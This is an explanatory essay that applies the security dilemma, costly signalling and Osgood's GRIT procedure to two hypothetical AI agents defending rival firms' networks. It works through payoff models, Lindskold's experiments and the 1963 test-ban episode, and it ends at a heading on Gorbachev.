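# Costly signals and graduated unilateral reassurance between AI agents

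## Why two peaceful agents can end up in conflict

A costly signal is an action that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose more by taking it. Political scientists study such signals as a way for rival states to reassure each other. Graduated unilateral reassurance is a related practice in which one side makes a small concession without waiting for an agreement, then goes further if the other side responds. Its best-known form is GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction), a procedure of announced steps that the psychologist Charles Osgood devised for the Cold War.

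Costly signals and graduated unilateral reassurance may be useful between automated agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and act on them without a person approving each step. Nearly all of the theory was written about governments, so it applies only partly to software. But the basic argument requires only two parties that make choices, cannot see each other's aims, and have nobody above them to enforce a bargain in time.

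### Two agents that scan

Agents A and B defend the computer networks of two rival firms. Each firm is its agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that can instruct, retrain or replace it. As part of its work, A scans machines by sending them small requests to learn which ones answer, what software they run and whether that software has known holes. A scans its own firm's machines. It also scans servers at suppliers and hosting companies that both firms use, because attacks on its firm have come from there. B does the same for its firm. An intruder preparing a break-in would start the same way, so each agent's requests look alarming in the other's logs.

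Each agent knows its own type but not the other's. A security-seeking agent prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other, while an expansionist agent prefers exploiting the other's restraint. ("Prefers" refers only to the outcomes an agent's choices favour.) *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) calls these types benign and hostile. Even if A and B are both security-seeking, they can end up treating each other as intruders.

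### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this situation a security dilemma. In the standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis observed that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. In ordinary life, he noted, a person can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. His example of the dilemma was Britain, which needed a large fleet to protect its shipping lanes but could use the same fleet to raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was aimed at Britain, but he thought the British overlooked that German colonies and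 trade were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

For A, patching its own firm's servers resembles the bars on the windows. Scanning the shared servers resembles the navy.

Jervis traced the dilemma to the lack of any international authority that can make and enforce laws. The analogy with software is loose, since A's and B's firms answer to courts. But a court acts long after an intrusion, and only if somebody can show who was behind it. So when A must decide whether to keep scanning, the law gives it about as little protection as Jervis's states had.

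Misreading makes conflict more likely. Jervis described two failures of empathy that reinforce each other. A government does not see that its arms may frighten others, and it then takes their objections as proof of bad intent. He quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty that any nation which felt threatened by it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, Soviet protests would have been a sign of guilt, even though a frightened Soviet Union would have protested just as an aggressive one would.

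Two peaceful AI agents could come to fear each other even without human vanity. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) presents a formal model in which an arms build-up provokes fear between perfectly rational, unbiased states. Here is an example with invented numbers. Let trust be the probability that one agent gives to the other being security-seeking, and suppose agent A's trust in agent B starts at 0.6. B then widens its scanning after an attack on a supplier. Suppose a security-seeking agent would do this half the time and an expansionist agent always would. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives A a new trust of (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1), or about 0.43. A has made no mistake, but it now trusts a peaceful agent less because that agent did something aggressors do more often. If A responds by widening its own scanning, B makes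 the same calculation about A.

Some writers therefore distinguish the two mechanisms. In his lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Stephen Van Evera uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception feeds, not for tragic spirals that come from security competition alone. The distinction matters for A and B because better reasoning could correct the misperception but would not remove the competition.

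### Two opposite errors

Backing down can calm a rival that is frightened and only seeks security, but it can embolden other rivals. Van Evera's handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, which summarises an earlier book by Jervis, describes how both punishment and concession can backfire. In a spiral, one side punishes the other, expecting better behaviour. The other becomes angry or frightened and acts more aggressively, and the first side concludes that its punishment was too mild. In a deterrence failure, one side makes a concession, also expecting better behaviour, but the other takes it for weakness and demands more. The other side may then ignore a serious warning because it no longer believes warnings.

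Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer by political scientists, uses the usual historical examples, the Anglo-German naval race for a spiral and Neville Chamberlain's concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938 for a deterrence failure. Jervis connected the two cases. Partly because of how British leaders understood the causes of the First World War, they were disposed to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, so they responded to an aggressor with concessions suited to a spiral. Knowing about the security dilemma made them more likely to make the opposite mistake of failing to deter an aggressor.

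In the example, A can respond to B's scanning by scanning harder or by pulling back. Scanning harder is a mistake if B is security-seeking, and pulling back may be a mistake if B is expansionist. According to Van Evera's handout, concessions are riskier when they add to the other side's power. This point applies well to networks. If A reassures B by opening its logs, an expansionist B gets a map of A's defences and can try things it could not try before.

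A two-type scheme is a simplification. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, described states that are both greedy and insecure. Pressure frightens such a state and concessions tempt it, so either policy can backfire. Van Evera also mentions aggressors that do not know they are aggressors, and thinks conciliation may be the safer course with them. Most of the formal work still uses two types, which is enough to show where the difficulty lies.

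### Why A cannot tell which case it is in

The correct policy depends on B's type, which A does not know. States face a similar problem. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, noted that wars have followed from both overestimating and underestimating an adversary's hostility, and that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards with every document open. British officials argued before 1914 about what Germany wanted, and Jervis thought it still uncertain whether the view that guided policy had been right. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, read Hitler correctly soon after Hitler took power, but Jervis could not find that Vansittart had reasoned better or had more evidence than the colleagues who disagreed with him.

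A is in a similar position. It sees requests arriving from B's addresses, and both types of agent send such requests. A may know how B behaved last month, but a patient intruder would also behave well until it was ready to attack.

### The payoffs and the threshold of trust

Game theory gives a more exact measure of how much trust A needs. Both agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate by leaving the shared servers alone or defect by continuing to probe them. The payoffs come from Yoder and Haynes's presentation of Kydd's model. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real network.

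| What happens | Payoff to a security-seeking agent | Payoff to an expansionist agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The types differ only in the top two rows. Both lose the same amount when the other side exploits them, and both prefer mutual restraint to mutual probing.

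Two security-seeking agents play a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit. Each hunter prefers the stag but will go after the rabbit if he expects the others to leave. Two expansionist agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other agent cooperates (2 instead of 1) or defects (0 instead of −1). If a security-seeking agent meets an expansionist one, the expansionist agent defects for the same reason, and the security-seeking agent's best reply is to defect too.

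A is security-seeking but does not know whether it is in the stag hunt or the mixed game. Let t be the probability A assigns to B being security-seeking. If A expects a security-seeking B to cooperate, then cooperating earns 2 with probability t and −1 with probability 1 − t, an average of 3t − 1. Defecting earns 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, an average of t. Cooperating is at least as good when 3t − 1 ≥ t, or t ≥ 1/2. In a single round with these payoffs, A should therefore cooperate only if it thinks B is at least as likely to be security-seeking as not.

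In the scanning calculation above, A's trust fell from 0.6 to 0.43, which took it below this threshold. A would therefore have cooperated before B widened its scanning but would defect afterwards.

Much depends on the assumption that a peaceful B will cooperate, and B may not, because it has the same doubts about A. If A puts t, the probability that B is peaceful, at 0.8 but thinks a peaceful B has only a 60 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that B cooperates is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and A should defect. Two peaceful agents, each fairly sure that the other is peaceful, can still fail to cooperate because neither is sure how the other sees it. Even at t = 1, mutual defection remains stable, since neither agent gains by cooperating alone. Kydd sets that outcome aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other.

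The threshold of 1/2 depends on these payoffs. If A lost 10 points instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector, because one intrusion could ruin its firm, the threshold would rise to 10/11, or about 0.91. If A lost only a quarter of a point, the threshold would drop to 0.2. Jervis thought the loss from being exploited was the strongest force behind the dilemma, and gave the years after the Napoleonic Wars as an example. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown itself, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not safely wait and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

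In a long-running debate in international relations, offensive realists argue that a state can never be confident of another's intentions and must act as though the other were hostile, which amounts to setting t at 0. With the payoffs in the table, that rule is wasteful. At t = 0.7, cooperation earns 1.1 on average and defection earns 0.7, and two security-seeking agents that both follow the rule get 0 each instead of 2. The rule makes much more sense when the threshold is 0.91. How closely A should follow it therefore depends largely on how badly B could hurt A.

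*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy, and that it is better to study how parties enforce agreements without a central authority. A single simultaneous choice is certainly a poor model of two agents that meet every day. But it isolates the part of the problem that trust alone has to solve, and richer models, including Kydd's two-round game, build on it.

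### Why "I mean no harm" says so little

B could tell A that its scans are defensive. Game theorists call this cheap talk, a message that doesn't reduce the sender's payoff or bind anyone. A security-seeking B would send it, and so would an expansionist B, which gains if A relaxes. If both types are certain to send the message, they pool, meaning that they act alike, and Bayes' rule leaves A's trust in B unchanged.

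Concessions can also be cheap talk. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd remarked that a concession of no military value would be cheap talk, since an aggressive state would not hesitate to make it too. If B promises to stop scanning a server that its firm switched off last year, the promise is no better evidence of peaceful intent than B saying "I mean no harm."

Talk can still help a little when two agents already trust each other's type and need to settle on cooperating, which was the difficulty in the case with 0.8 and 0.6. Even there, A should discount it somewhat, because a nervous B that intends to defect also does better if A cooperates (1 instead of 0). A learns nothing about B's type from talk. Yoder and Haynes make a related point about a 2013 model by Acharya and Ramsay, who took it as support for offensive realism. The model allows the players only cheap talk, so its pessimistic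 result leaves open what costly signals could do.

A costly signal works because one type of agent loses more by sending it than the other does. In the payoff table, an expansionist agent loses a point by not exploiting a cooperating partner, while a security-seeking agent gains one. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) made this difference the condition for reassurance, which is possible if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. As examples of such signals among states, Yoder and Haynes list cutting military spending, passing up easy chances to expand, and investing in mainly defensive technology.

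Suppose B gives up its access to the shared servers for a month, and that 90 per cent of security-seeking agents and 30 per cent of expansionist ones would do the same. If A's trust was 0.4, it rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or two thirds, and A now has reason to cooperate. If no expansionist agent had been willing to do this, the types would have separated, meaning that their actions differed and so revealed them, and A's trust would have risen to 1.

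The result in that example depends on the 30 per cent figure, which A would have to estimate. An expansionist agent may accept a month without access if it expects a larger opening afterwards. Theorists call this mimicry, and the first thing to consider about any move is whether it can be faked in this way. An honest sender's losses matter too, because B will not make a gesture that would lose it more than peace with A is worth. Exposure to attack is a separate concern, since a month without scanning may save B money but leave it unable to detect an attack from A.

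It also matters whether the signal stays accurate. Jervis pointed out that leaders who sincerely accept the status quo may change their minds and cannot bind their successors. Software agents can change faster. B's firm can retrain or replace B overnight, so a signal that was accurate on Monday may be wrong on Tuesday.

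## Osgood's graduated unilateral steps and their safeguards

Giving up the shared servers for a month is a large risk to take with a rival that may be expansionist. Charles Osgood proposed starting with a much smaller concession and letting the other side's response determine the size of the next one. He set out this procedure in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it "an arms race in reverse", a phrase that Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quoted during a later nuclear debate.

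Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, observed that deliberate escalation has four features: one side starts it without agreement, each step pushes the opponent to respond in kind, the steps are graduated, and tension rises. GRIT keeps the first three but aims to lower tension.

### The ten rules

Osgood's 1983 article gives ten rules, all of them written for nuclear-armed states. In shortened form, the initiator should:

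1. keep the capacity for unacceptable nuclear retaliation;
2. keep the capacity to meet a conventional attack with a conventional response of suitable size;
3. increase the risk of its steps only as the opponent reciprocates;
4. vary the steps in kind and in place;
5. design and describe them so as to emphasise a sincere intent to reduce tension;
6. announce each one publicly some time beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy;
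7. invite the opponent to reciprocate in some form;
8. carry out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything;
9. continue for a considerable period, even without reciprocation;
10. make the steps as unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible.

Other versions of GRIT have different safeguards. The six rules that Clinton St. Quarterly quoted from the 1962 book include one missing from the later ten, that the opponent should be unable to predict a step's kind, place or time until the initiator announces it. Presumably this stops the opponent from preparing to take advantage. Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, notes that a ten-point list from 1980 put much more weight than Osgood's original criteria on protecting the initiator. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, described a five-part strategy with no rule about keeping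 a reserve. Anyone who claims to follow GRIT should therefore say which version they mean, because the protective rules are the most likely to be missing.

The first four rules protect the initiator. Osgood did not ask either superpower to disarm first. He treated nuclear forces as a secure base from which a state could take limited risks, provided that it kept only the minimum needed for deterrence and made clear that the weapons were for retaliation. The initiator was to keep its conventional forces roughly equal to its opponent's where the two sides faced each other, though that level could fall, and to take its first steps in the least tense regions. Varying the steps keeps the initiator from becoming weak in any one area. It also gives the opponent more ways to respond, since repeated pressure in one place can feel like a threat.

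Three other rules make it clear to the other side what the step is. Suppose A stops scanning a shared server without announcing it. B sees the requests stop and could conclude that A has finished mapping the server and is ready to break in, or that A is now scanning from addresses B doesn't recognise. Announcing the step beforehand gives B another explanation, and B has some reason to believe it if B can check the step in its own logs. Osgood also warned against a large, sudden opening move, which an opponent might read as a loss of confidence and answer with more aggression.

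The invitation to reciprocate has to stay open-ended. Osgood reasoned that if A specifies exactly what B must do in return, the invitation becomes a demand and implies a threat. Horowitz set a stricter condition, that an initiative is genuine only if no demand for reciprocal action comes before or after it. An open-ended invitation is less clear, so B may respond with something that A doesn't recognise as a response, or that is worth less to A than what A gave up.

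The remaining rules make the steps credible. Carrying out an announced step on schedule shows that the initiator meant it, and continuing without an immediate answer shows that it was not a one-off gesture. Osgood demanded sincere intent partly because he thought that threats and conciliatory moves destroy each other's credibility. The initiator must therefore control de-escalation as tightly as it would control a war. For A's firm, this means controlling its other systems as well as A. If A leaves a server alone while an old scheduled tool belonging to the same firm keeps probing it, B has no reason to believe the announcement.

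### Persistence and graduated risk

The third and ninth rules are in tension because the initiator should not raise its risk without reciprocation, but should continue even if none comes. Osgood reconciled them by having an unanswered initiator continue with steps of about the same risk. He compared the effect to steady pounding on a nail, and said that the risk in GRIT comes "in small packages". But a long series of small risks can add up to a large loss, and the risks are no longer small after some success.

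An example with invented numbers shows both problems. Suppose A can reduce its scanning in steps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If B reciprocates a step, A gains twice the size of the step. If B exploits or ignores it, A loses the size of the step, because A has given up information and received nothing in return.

First, suppose B never responds. A stays at 0.1 per step, as the third rule directs, so it loses 0.3 if it stops after three steps and 10 if it continues for a hundred. The ninth rule sets no limit except "a considerable period".

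Suppose B reciprocates the first three steps and exploits the fourth. A gains 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4 and then loses 0.8, which leaves it with 0.6. If A reads the two rules literally, it continues at about the same risk and takes two more steps of 0.8. B exploits those too, and A ends at 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0. If A instead falls back to steps of 0.1 after the first breach, it loses only 0.2 over two more exploited steps and ends at +0.4.

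Osgood might have rejected the literal reading, because he wanted each step to stay within limits that the initiator judges from past reciprocation, and a breach is part of that record. But his third rule does not distinguish an opponent that ignores a step from one that exploits it. The example also illustrates Wheeler's objection, cited by Bidgood, that nothing in GRIT itself ensures that an actor will remain trustworthy on issues with higher stakes and greater temptation. When A takes the step of 0.8, it has seen how B behaves at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, but never at 0.8.

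A therefore needs one rule for silence and another for a breach. After a breach, it should return at once to the smallest step. After silence, it can keep taking small steps for a while, because each one risks little and B may only be frightened. Suppose A's trust in B is 0.6, a security-seeking B answers any given step half the time, and an expansionist B never answers. After four silences, A's trust falls to about 0.09, so the chance that B answers a fifth step is only about 4 per cent. But if an answer means that B will reciprocate the whole series, it is worth 3.0 to A. The fifth step then has an expected gain of 0.13 against an expected loss of 0.10, so it is just worth taking, but a sixth is not. Stopping after three unanswered steps is more cautious, and is sensible if some expansionist agents would answer the small steps in order to reach the large one, because an answer is then worth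 less.

A's risk also depends on how fast its steps grow. Because A's steps double and a reciprocated step earns twice its size, a single breach cannot leave A worse off once B has answered at least one step. If the steps tripled, a first breach at any point would leave A down by 0.1, the size of the opening step. With faster growth, the possible loss would rise at each stage. In general, if a reciprocated step earns r times its size, A can multiply its steps by up to 1 + r each time without risking more than the opening step on a first breach. When r is 1, A can at most double its steps within this limit.

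Falling back creates a credibility problem, because the eighth rule requires A to carry out what it has announced. If A has already announced a step of 0.8 when B breaches the previous one, A must either break its word or accept a probable loss. A can avoid this by announcing the fallback together with the step. Horowitz described a similar approach, which he called a unilateral arms limitation system, in which a nation states publicly what it will do if others take advantage of its restraint. A could announce that it will leave a server alone for a week, but will resume scanning if it detects an intrusion from B's addresses, so that resuming would not break its word. This is compatible with Osgood's warning about threats as long as the condition is an attack and not a mere failure to reciprocate.

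### GRIT and tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a simpler way to limit exploitation. A player cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's previous move. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, describe how the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited scholars to enter strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a computer tournament. Tit-for-tat was the simplest of the 15 entries and won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 strategies, and tit-for-tat won again.

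GRIT and tit-for-tat both reward cooperation and avoid large losses to a persistent exploiter. They differ most when the two sides are already in conflict. Two tit-for-tat players that have just defected will copy each other's defections indefinitely. The textbook chapter *Escalation and Deescalation* uses the Sicilian vendetta as its example of reciprocation that cannot end until someone makes the first conciliatory move. GRIT is a procedure for making that move and repeating it if the first attempt fails.

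The chapter also uses a version of Lewis Fry Richardson's arms race model, which helps show how much a first move can do. Each side's hostile activity rises with the other's activity, falls with its own inclination to back off, and gets a constant push from hostility. With the chapter's parameters (0.3 for reciprocation, 0.8 for backing off and 5 for hostility), both sides settle at 5 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 10. If A alone doubles its inclination to back off, A settles at about 4.6 and B at about 8.0. B's activity falls because it has less to react to, even though its own dispositions haven't changed. But it falls less than A's, and *Escalation and Deescalation* concludes that coercion falls to zero only if the hostility disappears.

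The table compares strategies using the earlier numbers. Under tit-for-tat, A stops after any step that B fails to answer. Under GRIT with a fallback, A returns to 0.1 after a breach and stops after three failures in a row.

| What B does | Tit-for-tat | GRIT, read literally | GRIT with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers | −0.1 | −0.3 after three steps, and falling | −0.3 |
| Answers three steps, then exploits every step | +0.6 | −1.0 after three breaches, and falling | +0.4 |
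| Ignores two steps, then answers all the rest | −0.1 | +2.8 | +2.8 |

The fallback version loses 0.2 more than tit-for-tat against each of the first two kinds of B, but it also wins cooperation from a B that needs time to be convinced. The extra loss is worthwhile only if such agents are common enough. Some laboratory evidence from people supports this approach. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, reported that both cooperative and competitive players responded cooperatively to GRIT but not to tit-for-tat.

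Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If A and B are cooperating and A misreads one harmless request as an attack, A defects in the next round, B copies that defection in the round after, and the two continue to take turns defecting. With the payoffs used earlier, a security-seeking agent then alternates between 1 and −1, for an average of 0, which is no better than permanent mutual defection. GRIT avoids this because A does not have to answer every defection with one of its own.

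But the same patience can be exploited. Crescenzi and colleagues give the example of tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod found that it would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it, yet it came 24th in the second. An opponent can defect every other round against it without triggering retaliation. How forgiving A should be depends on its opponent's strategy, which A does not know. A could limit the damage by forgiving freely at 0.1 and hardly at all at 0.8.

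### Which safeguards carry over to fast software

Osgood wrote about governments, which take days to decide on a step and can usually see within weeks whether the other side has responded. A and B could go through the whole series in under a second. Some of his safeguards work better for software than for states, and others need changes.

A program can easily stop scanning at a stated time because no parliament or general can delay it, and B can confirm within moments that requests from A's known addresses have stopped. But A may have other addresses that B does not know about, so B can verify the announced step but not A's conduct as a whole.

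Osgood asked only for "some reasonable interval" between announcing a step and taking it. For software, that interval should depend on the slowest party that has to understand the step. If engineers at B's firm approve changes to B's behaviour, the interval must be hours or days, even though B could read the announcement immediately. However, a long interval also gives an expansionist B time to prepare for the moment when A stops looking. A could reduce that advantage by announcing the exact hour but choosing the server unpredictably, in the spirit of the 1962 rule.

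Speed most affects the exposure calculation. The example assumed that A loses the size of the step in a breach, which is true only if A notices the first breach before B can commit a second. If B can exploit a step of 0.8 five times before A reacts, A loses 4.0, far more than the 1.4 it had gained. A should therefore measure a step by the damage B could do before A detects it and responds. A should also set a minimum time at each level, long enough for slow intrusions to come to light. Otherwise A would count a thousand reciprocated steps in one second as a long record, though they are evidence about B's conduct during only that second.

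Some steps are also impossible to reverse. A can resume scanning at any time, but it cannot make B forget logs that A has shown it. An intruder that used a quiet week to plant hidden access will still have it after A falls back to 0.1. The calculation above is reliable only for steps whose harm stops when the step stops, so these should come first.

Spreading steps over different areas protects a state because weakness in one region need not weaken it in another. Computer networks are often less separate than regions. If the same password opens a supplier's server and a hosting company's server, monitoring both less closely is one large step. A needs to check that an intruder could not move from one area to the other before it treats them as separate.

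Osgood's case for persistence depended on human psychology. He thought that pressure builds with each announced act, and that an opponent becomes conciliatory mostly through its own voluntary concessions. There is no reason to assume that B works this way. If B follows fixed rules that ignore A's restraint, repeating the steps will achieve nothing more. If B revises its trust on evidence, repetition can help, but only to the extent that an expansionist A would have been less likely to continue. A might do better to find out whether B can take account of announcements at all before putting much effort into them.

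### What A should hold in reserve

A retained reserve is the capacity to retaliate that an agent keeps while it makes concessions. For the superpowers Osgood wrote about, this was the ability to destroy an attacker after absorbing a first strike. The ability to break into B's network would not be a sensible reserve for A, because B fears such a break-in and carrying one out would probably expose A's firm to legal action.

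A can instead keep the ability to take away what B gains from cooperation. It can block B's addresses, resume scanning the shared servers at short notice, and report evidence of an intrusion to its own firm and the hosting company. It can also limit what B gains from attacking by keeping backups that B can't reach and continuing to monitor its own machines. Backups and monitoring make the punishments usable, since A can respond to a breach only if it detects and survives it.

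So A should never concede the tools it would use to detect a betrayal. It can stop scanning a supplier's server and keep the alarms on its own server, but it should not let B see how the alarms work. Osgood also wanted the reserve to be the minimum needed to deter, and its retaliatory purpose to be explicit. If A keeps a large stock of intrusion tools and calls them a reserve, B has good reason to doubt it.

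Under the payoffs from the first section, such a reserve would deter an expansionist B if the chance of another round is always above one-half. Mutual cooperation gives B 1 in each round. Exploiting A gives it 2 once, and if A then goes back to probing for good, B gets 0 from then on. If the chance of another round is always exactly one-half, continued cooperation is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2, the same as exploitation. With any higher chance, cooperation is worth more, though B would still prefer to exploit A if it could do so without consequences.

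This only works when the rounds are of similar size. In a GRIT sequence the rounds grow, and once B has reached the largest step, it may have more to gain from one betrayal than from all the small steps that could follow. A can reduce that temptation by dividing the last step into parts, so that B always has something left to lose.

Osgood's second rule calls for responses graded in size, so that a state need not choose between ignoring a minor attack and starting a nuclear war. A could answer unexplained probing of one server by resuming its own scans of that server, and save a complete block for a confirmed intrusion. *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) found in an experiment that people cooperated more in response to an opponent's promises if the opponent had previously retaliated in equal measure than if it had retaliated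 more weakly or more harshly.

A should be slower to use its strongest responses than its weakest ones. Someone else may have taken over B's machines or forged its addresses, and a mistaken block could start the cycle of retaliation described above. Resuming a scan is easy to undo, so A can do it automatically. A complete block can wait until a person at A's firm has looked at the evidence, if A's defences can hold out that long.

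## Tests of graduated conciliation in the laboratory and in history

Osgood based GRIT on psychology and deterrence theory, and in 1962 he had little direct evidence that people would answer announced concessions with concessions of their own. From the 1970s the psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested this in laboratory games, and other scholars looked for the same pattern in the Cold War. The laboratory results mostly favour GRIT, but the games leave out the danger that matters most to A, an opponent that plans to exploit it. The historical cases involved real danger, but their outcomes had so many causes that it is hard to credit any one of them.

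### Lindskold's experiments

Lindskold usually had subjects play many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent that followed a script. In a 1979 study, for example, 96 subjects faced an opponent that cooperated half the time, then followed either GRIT or a control strategy, and finally cooperated in every round. Some subjects chose before the opponent, some after it and some at the same time. A subject who chooses first risks being exploited, while one who chooses second can safely take advantage of a cooperative move. When A announces a pause in its scanning, B is in the second position, because it can check its logs before deciding what to do.

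*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) compared GRIT with three other scripts over 30 rounds, using 32 individuals and 32 groups. Only about eight of each faced any given script. The GRIT script combined a general statement of intent, announcements of its specific choices and some retaliation against exploitation. A competitive script used announcements to deceive, another played tit-for-tat without messages, and a control script cooperated half the time. GRIT drew more cooperation than any of the others, from both groups and individuals.

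The comparison with tit-for-tat is confounded because the GRIT script could communicate and the tit-for-tat script could not. GRIT's advantage may have come from the announcements alone, in which case a tit-for-tat player that announced its moves might have done as well. In a 1981 study, Lindskold examined different ways to announce conciliation. The source of GRIT's advantage matters for A because A could add announcements to almost any strategy, but they would help only if B could interpret them.

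In the last ten rounds all four scripts cooperated every time and announced nothing. By the end of those rounds, subjects who had faced any script other than GRIT, including a deceitful one, were cooperating about as much as those who had faced GRIT. If A behaved like these subjects, an expansionist B could deceive it, behave well for ten rounds and then be treated the same as an honest agent. A should therefore keep a record of past deceptions and give it some weight, which is easier for a program than for a person.

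The 1976 experiment on retaliation by Lindskold and colleagues supports Osgood's graded responses less strongly than its main result suggests. The researchers had 60 women threaten a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When a subject imposed the penalty, the opponent could take 0, 5, 10 or 20 points in return. After that first exchange, the opponent began sending honest promises to cooperate.

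Equal retaliation, ten points for ten, had an advantage in the first block of promises, but the advantage then faded, and an opponent that had not retaliated at all did not do significantly worse. The researchers thought it faded because the script never answered exploitation of its promises with a competitive choice. If they were right, A gains little from having been firm once and has to respond to each new breach, however friendly its announcements are.

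None of these experiments put the initiator at risk, because the initiator was a scripted opponent with nothing to lose. The researchers measured how much the subjects cooperated, not how much a GRIT player would lose to a hostile opponent. The subjects were students playing for small stakes. The 1983 study separated cooperative players from competitive ones and found that GRIT worked with both, but a student who plays competitively for an hour is a poor stand-in for an intruder willing to behave well for months. Lindskold's 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin* brought together research on trust and conciliation, but a review cannot remove a limitation shared by the experiments it covers.

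Laboratory games with rounds of equal size also leave out the growth in Osgood's steps. Suppose an expansionist B earns a payoff equal to a step's size by cooperating and twice that by exploiting it, and knows which step is the last. Over four steps of size 1, B earns 4 if it cooperates throughout and 5 if it cheats at the end, which is 25% more. If the steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, B earns 1.5 if it cooperates throughout and 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3 if it cheats at the end, which is over 50% more. A patient aggressor therefore has more reason to imitate a cooperator in a real GRIT sequence than in a game with equal rounds, so laboratory success probably overstates how safe the procedure is.

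### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

In a June 1963 speech at American University, President Kennedy acknowledged a kind of parity with the Soviet Union and suggested that the United States might share responsibility for the Cold War. He also announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not test there either. According to Kriesberg (1984), in *Social theory and the de-escalation of international conflict*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev responded immediately with gestures of his own. That summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment" in 1967, and it has been the standard example of GRIT ever since.

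Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests fits Osgood's rules quite well. He announced it publicly, without a prior agreement, and other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere. The United States kept its whole arsenal and could still test underground. Kennedy also said in advance under what condition he would resume testing, much as A could announce a fallback along with a step.

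But Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric tests gave up little at first, because the United States had completed a large series of them in 1962. An aggressive American government might well have made the same offer. The speech may have persuaded Khrushchev less because of the tests Kennedy gave up than because he was willing to say things in front of American voters that hurt him politically.

Kennedy's initiative was also less unilateral than it appeared. Kriesberg notes that Khrushchev had already indicated privately that he was interested in a test ban and wanted an opening gesture. Kennedy therefore took much less risk than Osgood's initiator, who must act without knowing whether the other side will respond. In the example, this would be like B's firm telling A's firm over the phone that it would welcome a pause in scanning.

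Other things also pushed both governments towards a treaty. The Soviet Union had broken with China, and a test ban gave it a way to put pressure on the Chinese and appeal to other countries. Radioactive fallout had caused public alarm and protest. Soviet and Western scientists had discussed the technical problems for years at the Pugwash conferences, which were informal meetings. Kriesberg concludes that when so many conditions come together, it is hard to tell which were essential. The treaty might have followed a quieter opening, or the speech might have failed without the Soviet quarrel with China.

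It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bidgood found two entries for Osgood's book in the guide to Kennedy's papers, one for a copy that a man in Ann Arbor sent. The entries show that the book reached the White House, but not that anybody there used it. Osgood joined an advisory board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1964, after the treaty.

### Did the superpowers reciprocate?

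Event data offer a rough check on whether the two governments responded to each other's actions. Edward Azar and other researchers scored the actions of states towards one another by how cooperative or hostile they were. Kriesberg used these scores to identify the years after the Second World War in which a superpower's cooperative actions towards the other outweighed its hostile ones. These years were 1963, 1964 and 1971 to 1976 for the United States, and 1955, 1957 and 1972 to 1975 for the Soviet Union.

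American and Soviet conduct were both cooperative on balance only from 1972 to 1975. In 1955 and 1957, Soviet conduct was cooperative on balance and American conduct was not. In 1963 and 1964, the years of the Kennedy experiment, the reverse was true, which makes it harder to treat 1963 as a clear case of matched concessions.

The measure is crude, however. Soviet conduct could have moved from very hostile to slightly hostile in 1963, in a real response to Kennedy, without appearing on the list. Yearly totals also cannot show who was responding to whom. Both governments were cooperative in the early 1970s, but Kriesberg thinks that each may have been moving separately towards a new view of which conflict mattered most. To separate reciprocity from a shared cause, a researcher would need to check over shorter periods whether one side's concessions came before the other's more often than chance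 would explain. This would be much easier for A and B, which keep logs with exact times.

### Gorbachev's unilateral steps

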